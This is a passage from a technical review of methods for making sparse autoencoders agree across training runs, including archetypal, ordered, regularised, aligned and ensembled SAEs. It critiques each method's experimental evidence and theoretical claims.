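Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found that SAEs trained on vision models depend heavily on the seed. They suggest that ordinary training lets decoder vectors drift away from the data, in directions that depend on where they started. In their archetypal SAE, every decoder vector must therefore be a weighted average of real activations:

dᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ, with wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1.

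The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data. For three points in a plane, it is the triangle with those points as corners.

Learning one weight for each of hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so Fel's team use k-means to sort the activations into 32,000 clusters and build the decoder vectors from the cluster averages, or centroids. The centroids miss the outermost points of the data, which hurts reconstruction, so a relaxed version adds a learned correction of length at most δ to each decoder vector.

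The table shows results for DINOv2 with 2,000 latents. Agreement is the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching. Convex NMF is an older method that also builds its directions from data points.

| Method | Agreement between runs | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
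| Relaxed archetypal | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The relaxed archetypal SAE thus seems to combine the consistency of the older method with the reconstruction of a TopK SAE.

Fel and colleagues also prove a bound on how much two archetypal dictionaries can differ. If the two data matrices differ by at most ε, the dictionaries differ by at most √m·ε + 2√m·‖A‖, where m is the number of latents and ‖A‖ is the overall size of the data. For identical data, the first term is zero but the second remains. The second term only reflects that vectors of limited length can't be arbitrarily far apart, so the theorem doesn't imply that two runs on the same data will agree.

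Two further tests compare the SAEs with known answers. One uses the directions that an image classifier's last layer uses for its classes. On two other vision models, ConvNeXt and ViT, with 32,000 latents, the average cosine between a class direction and the closest decoder vector was higher for the relaxed archetypal SAE (0.56 and 0.50) than for TopK (0.17 and 0.29). But centroids of image activations may already lie near these directions, and Fel's team did not test an ordinary SAE that starts from the centroids.

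The other test uses collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and SAEs with one latent per object. The score for each object is the accuracy of the latent that best predicts whether it is in the picture. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 81% for TopK and 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE. With 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would be right 80% of the time, so the difference is larger than it looks. This test checks the codes against a known answer, which few studies of seed dependence do.

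The constraint can also exclude the true features. In the earlier example of a tie, the activations fill a square with opposite corners at (1, 1) and (2, 2). The square is its own convex hull, and neither true direction, (1, 0) or (0, 1), passes through it. A strict archetypal SAE with two latents can reconstruct every point only if its decoder vectors are the other two corners, (2, 1) and (1, 2). The constraint breaks the tie, but every perfectly trained run would find the same wrong dictionary. If each feature sometimes appeared alone, the data would contain points along the true directions, and the constraint would allow decoder vectors in those directions.

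### Removing the shared start

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that the archetypal runs all started from the same dictionary. In the pseudocode of Fel and colleagues, the first decoder vector starts at centroid 1, the second at centroid 2, and so on, and all runs use the same centroids. The encoder weights and the order of the training data can still differ between runs. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started from different random dictionaries.

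Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, or agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs with different starts move closer together. To see how much the constraint contributes, they kept the shared start but removed the constraint. They also gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same centroids as its starting decoder vectors. These two conditions are the same model written in two ways, so their identical results are a check on the code and count as one piece of evidence.

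The vision data were DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits, the example in Fel's public notebook. The language data came from layer 6 of Pythia 160M. In the table, distance is 1 minus the average cosine after one-to-one matching, so a distance of 0.433 means an average cosine of 0.567.

| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Explained variance, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | Explained variance, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
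| TopK, random starts | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The shared start alone gave the highest agreement on both networks. Adding the archetypal constraint made the runs less similar and the reconstruction worse, especially on Pythia.

In another experiment on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung gave each archetypal run its own random mixture of the centroids as a starting dictionary. Over 50 million tokens, the average distance from a decoder vector to its nearest neighbour in the other run fell from 0.88 to about 0.35. The archetypal constraint slowed convergence, since the distance fell to about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts.

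Archetypal runs with a shared start stayed at a distance of zero from each other throughout this experiment, whereas in the earlier comparison on Pythia they ended 0.170 apart. The two experiments used different text and training lengths, but the paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

A large average activation can also inflate the cosine similarity between centroids. Every centroid contains that average, so centroids look similar even when the rest of each one is unrelated. For example, suppose two vectors share a component of length 0.75, and each also has its own component of length 1, with all three components perpendicular. Their cosine is 0.75²/(0.75² + 1) = 0.36. The Pythia centroids had the same average cosine before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation, and the DINOv2 centroids averaged 0.30. After the subtraction, both averages were close to zero.

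Fel and colleagues say they standardised their data, which would remove the average, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library. Some of the published agreement may therefore come from uncentred data, although the public code may differ from the code behind the published table. This problem doesn't affect the results for the shared start, because Brzozowski and Chung centred the activations in all the conditions above.

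Brzozowski and Chung tested one class of images and one layer of a small language model, and didn't search for the best settings. Their vision SAEs explained only about 57% of the variance, versus 89% in the original study. They also didn't repeat the tests with known answers, and they leave open whether the constraint has benefits other than stability. Fel's team do not appear to have published a reply.

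If k-means found nearly the same centroids from different random starts, the data would determine the SAE's starting point, and agreement between SAEs started from those centroids would be informative. Neither study tests this, because both use one set of centroids for all runs. Fixing the start is a sensible way to make an experiment repeatable, but the result may be one of many dictionaries that fit the data equally well, so repeating it doesn't show that the features are identifiable. Feature anchoring has a similar limitation, because every run receives the same known directions.

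### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

Paulo and Belrose reported a shared seed for Gemma 2 SAEs from a public collection, which Lieberum, Varma and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gemma Scope*. With a shared seed, latent 500, for example, probably starts with the same direction in every SAE of the same shape. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, so latent 500 could end up similar in two layers even if a run from another seed on either layer would have learned something else. Some of the matches between layers surely reflect real similarity. Retraining the SAE for one of the two layers from another seed would show how many matches depend on the shared seed.

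### Ordered latents

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, provide a measurement of this effect while testing a different idea. Their ordered SAE gives every latent a rank. Training minimises

Σ pₗ‖x − x̂ₗ‖²,

where x̂ₗ is the reconstruction from the first l latents only, and pₗ is the weight on that reconstruction. The first latent contributes to every term and the last to only one, so the most useful features should come first. Matryoshka SAEs use the same principle with a handful of group sizes, which leaves latents free to swap places within a group.

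Differences in the order of the latents are harmless, so fixing the order makes runs easier to compare but doesn't make the directions any more certain. But according to Wang and colleagues' theorem, the dictionary with the lowest loss consists of the true features in order of frequency, provided those features satisfy the spark condition.

A small example contradicts the theorem. Let the features be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), each appearing alone on half of the inputs with strength 1. At most one latent may be active per input, and the loss weights reconstructions from the first latent alone and from both latents equally. The true dictionary has no error with both latents available, but it misses the second feature with only the first, so its loss is 0.25. A single latent halfway between the two features has a squared error of 0.2 on every input, whether or not a second latent is available,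 so its loss is lower than the true dictionary's. This is the hedging that Chanin and colleagues found in narrow SAEs. The proof doesn't account for it because it assumes that changing the last latent can always reduce any remaining error.

Ordered SAEs nevertheless did well on synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions. Each input had five active features, and some features were much more common than others. The SAEs had 100 latents, and the scores are averages over ten seeds.

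| SAE | Agreement between runs | Match with the true features | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.034 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.007 |

The TopK dictionaries resembled each other more than they resembled the true dictionary, so the runs must have shared some of their errors. The researchers also compared each run's codes with the true strengths and with the codes from other runs, but they show the results as images for single pairs of runs.

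The advantage depended on the setup. On data modelled on the synthetic tests of Song and colleagues, ordered SAEs matched the true features about as well as TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, with a score of about 0.9 when all features were almost equally common. They had a higher reconstruction error than the other types.

On Gemma-2-2B, Wang's team trained nine seeds of each type of SAE with 4,096 latents. The order of the latents had a rank correlation of almost 0.8 between ordered SAEs, compared with about 0.5 between Matryoshka SAEs with fixed groups. But the average cosine similarity across the whole dictionary was lower for ordered SAEs than for either kind of Matryoshka SAE. Only the first thousand or so latents were more consistent. Ordered SAEs also had slightly worse reconstruction, so the team compared checkpoints with similar reconstruction errors. The comparison did not include an ordinary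 TopK SAE.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of a shared starting point by training SAEs on Pythia 70M with two text collections, the Pile and Dolma. When two ordered SAEs used different text but the same seed, the order of their latents agreed almost perfectly and their average cosine similarity was 0.8. Both scores were lower with different seeds. The team suspects that the later latents barely move during training, because the order of the latents changed little between the start and the end. Latents that learn almost nothing can therefore raise agreement between runs that start from the same initialization.

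### Penalising large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds the sum of all squared weights to the loss. In the main experiments, the decoder vectors have a fixed length, so the penalty can shrink only the encoder weights. The reconstruction loss does little to offset this shrinkage for a latent that is rarely active. Once the latent's encoder weights are too small for its strength to be among the k largest, only the penalty affects them, and they shrink to zero.

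The TopK SAEs had 16,384 latents and used activations from Pythia 70M. Each of the three runs started from its own random weights. The paper uses "tied" initialisation to mean that the encoder and decoder within one SAE start with matching directions. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, the share of live latents that recurred in the other runs rose from under 2% to about 35% with the penalty.

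The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the latents, so the number of shared latents rose much less than their share. At k = 40, 1,699 latents were left, and 35% of them, or about 600, were shared. Without the penalty, 2% of 16,384 were shared, or about 330.

A smaller dictionary alone might have produced the same gain, since Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with fewer latents agree more. The authors suspect that dictionary size explains much of the improvement, but they did not train an unregularised SAE with about 1,700 latents to check. The baseline was also unusually inconsistent. Its average nearest-neighbour cosine was at most 0.32, whereas the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia 160M, with the same number of latents, averaged 0.82 under one-to-one matching.

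The regularised SAEs often did well on standard benchmarks, including how well the language model predicts text from the reconstructed activations. The paper also reports that adding a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations changed the generated text as intended in 13.0% of cases, compared with 6.3% without regularisation. The 13.0% covers only the 185 of 300 sampled regularised latents that had a usable description, whereas all 300 unregularised latents had one. Counting the 115 regularised latents without a description as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%.

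### Aligning encoder and decoder

In related work, Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrain the relation between a latent's encoder direction e and its decoder vector d. If a single latent with no offset reconstructs an activation perfectly, then x = sd, where the strength s equals e·x. Substituting x gives s = s(e·d), so e·d must be 1. Aligned training enforces this for every latent by computing the encoder direction as

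e = z + d(1 − z·d)/‖d‖²,

where z is a vector that training can change freely. For d = (1, 0), the encoder can be (1, t) for any t, so it can still tilt to avoid responding to similar features. A stricter rule that makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder gave worse reconstruction in their tests.

On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, aligned SAEs generally reconstructed activations better than standard ones at the same sparsity. For ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, alignment reduced the share of dead latents from about 20% to almost zero. Bias adaptation is also meant to make runs agree.

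On Gemma, with a dictionary of about 65,000 latents, aligned SAEs trained with different seeds also agreed more than standard ones. Brzozowski and Chung show this only as curves over training. Their score averages nearest-neighbour cosines over all latents, so fewer dead latents could raise it even if the live ones were no more consistent. A separate score for live latents would show whether they were.

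They attribute the gain to the removal of a rotational freedom between encoder and decoder. However, the constraint permits all three kinds of failure described in this report:

- In the tied solution with encoder directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) and decoder vectors (⅔, −⅓) and (−⅓, ⅔), both inner products are 1.
- In the stuck SAE, the mixed latent has encoder (1, 1) and decoder (½, ½), whose inner product is 1. The dead latent can meet the constraint too, for instance with (−1, 0) as both encoder and decoder.
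- In the parent-child example, the parent's latent has encoder a − b and decoder a. The blended latent can have encoder √2·b and decoder (a + b)/√2. Both inner products are again 1.

Aligned training may still lead more runs to the same solution, since it changes the path of training. But it doesn't rule out the wrong dictionaries, and Brzozowski and Chung did not test it on data with known features or compare the codes of different runs.

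### Combining several SAEs

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) combines several SAEs instead of making single runs agree. Naive bagging trains SAEs from different random initial weights and averages their reconstructions. This is equivalent to one large SAE that contains all their latents, with each latent's strength divided by the number of SAEs. Boosting trains each new SAE on the error left by the previous ones, so that it learns something different.

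Averaging the reconstructions of several SAEs can improve reconstruction even if no single SAE gets better. If two SAEs make errors of +0.2 and −0.2 on the same entry of an activation, the average of their reconstructions has no error on that entry. The squared error of the averaged reconstruction is never larger than the average of the separate squared errors.

Gadgil and colleagues tested ensembles of SAEs on three language models, with 800 million training tokens. They report that the ensembles reconstructed activations better and were more stable than a single larger SAE with the same total number of latents. They measure stability by finding the most similar feature in another run, and a pool of SAEs is more likely to contain a close match. When Paulo and Belrose searched eight other runs instead of one, the share of matched latents rose from 42% to about 65%, although no individual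 SAE had become more reproducible.

The comparison with a larger SAE controls for the number of latents, but large SAEs tend to be less consistent than small ones, so an ensemble of small SAEs could look more stable just because its members are small. Bagging also keeps duplicates, since a feature that every member finds appears once per member. The combined code has more active latents than any single member's. The pooled dictionary of Gerasimov and colleagues avoids these duplicates and favours latents that recur.

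The weight-regularisation paper describes Mutual Feature Regularization, which trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. Agreement within such a group isn't independent evidence, because training encourages it. A fair test of any method that makes SAEs influence one another during training would compare two groups trained separately.

The same paper cites a method that trains SAEs one after another, carrying the most useful latents into the next run as frozen encoder directions. The method ended with a core of 197 latents out of about 65,000. Each run starts with the core from the previous run, so these latents' persistence is weaker evidence of stability than if they had recurred in independent runs.

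### Training on text from the model itself

*FaithfulSAE* (2025) changes the training data but not the SAE. A language model generates the text from only a start-of-sequence token, so the text follows the model's own predictions. The study trains two TopK SAEs with different seeds on this text, then repeats the training with the same seeds on other datasets. It measures agreement mainly by the share of features that both SAEs learn.

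This design varies the starting weights independently, but it can't show by itself why agreement changes. Generated text could separate features that always occur together in other text, which would help an SAE choose between otherwise equally good sets of features. It could also raise agreement by being less varied, which would leave an SAE fewer features to choose from. To distinguish these explanations, one could test both sets of SAEs on the same varied text and check whether they still find features that are rare in the generated text.

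The studies also differ in which weights they vary between runs and in whether they test anything besides agreement between dictionaries.

| Method | Starting weights that differ between runs | Codes tested | Known features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypal SAE | encoder only | against objects in collages | objects and classifier directions |
| Ordered latents | encoder and decoder | against true strengths and between runs | synthetic features |
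| Weight regularisation | encoder and decoder | no comparison between runs | none |
| Aligned training | encoder and decoder | no comparison between runs | none |
| Ensembles | encoder and decoder | no comparison between runs | none |
| *FaithfulSAE* | encoder and decoder | no comparison between runs | none |
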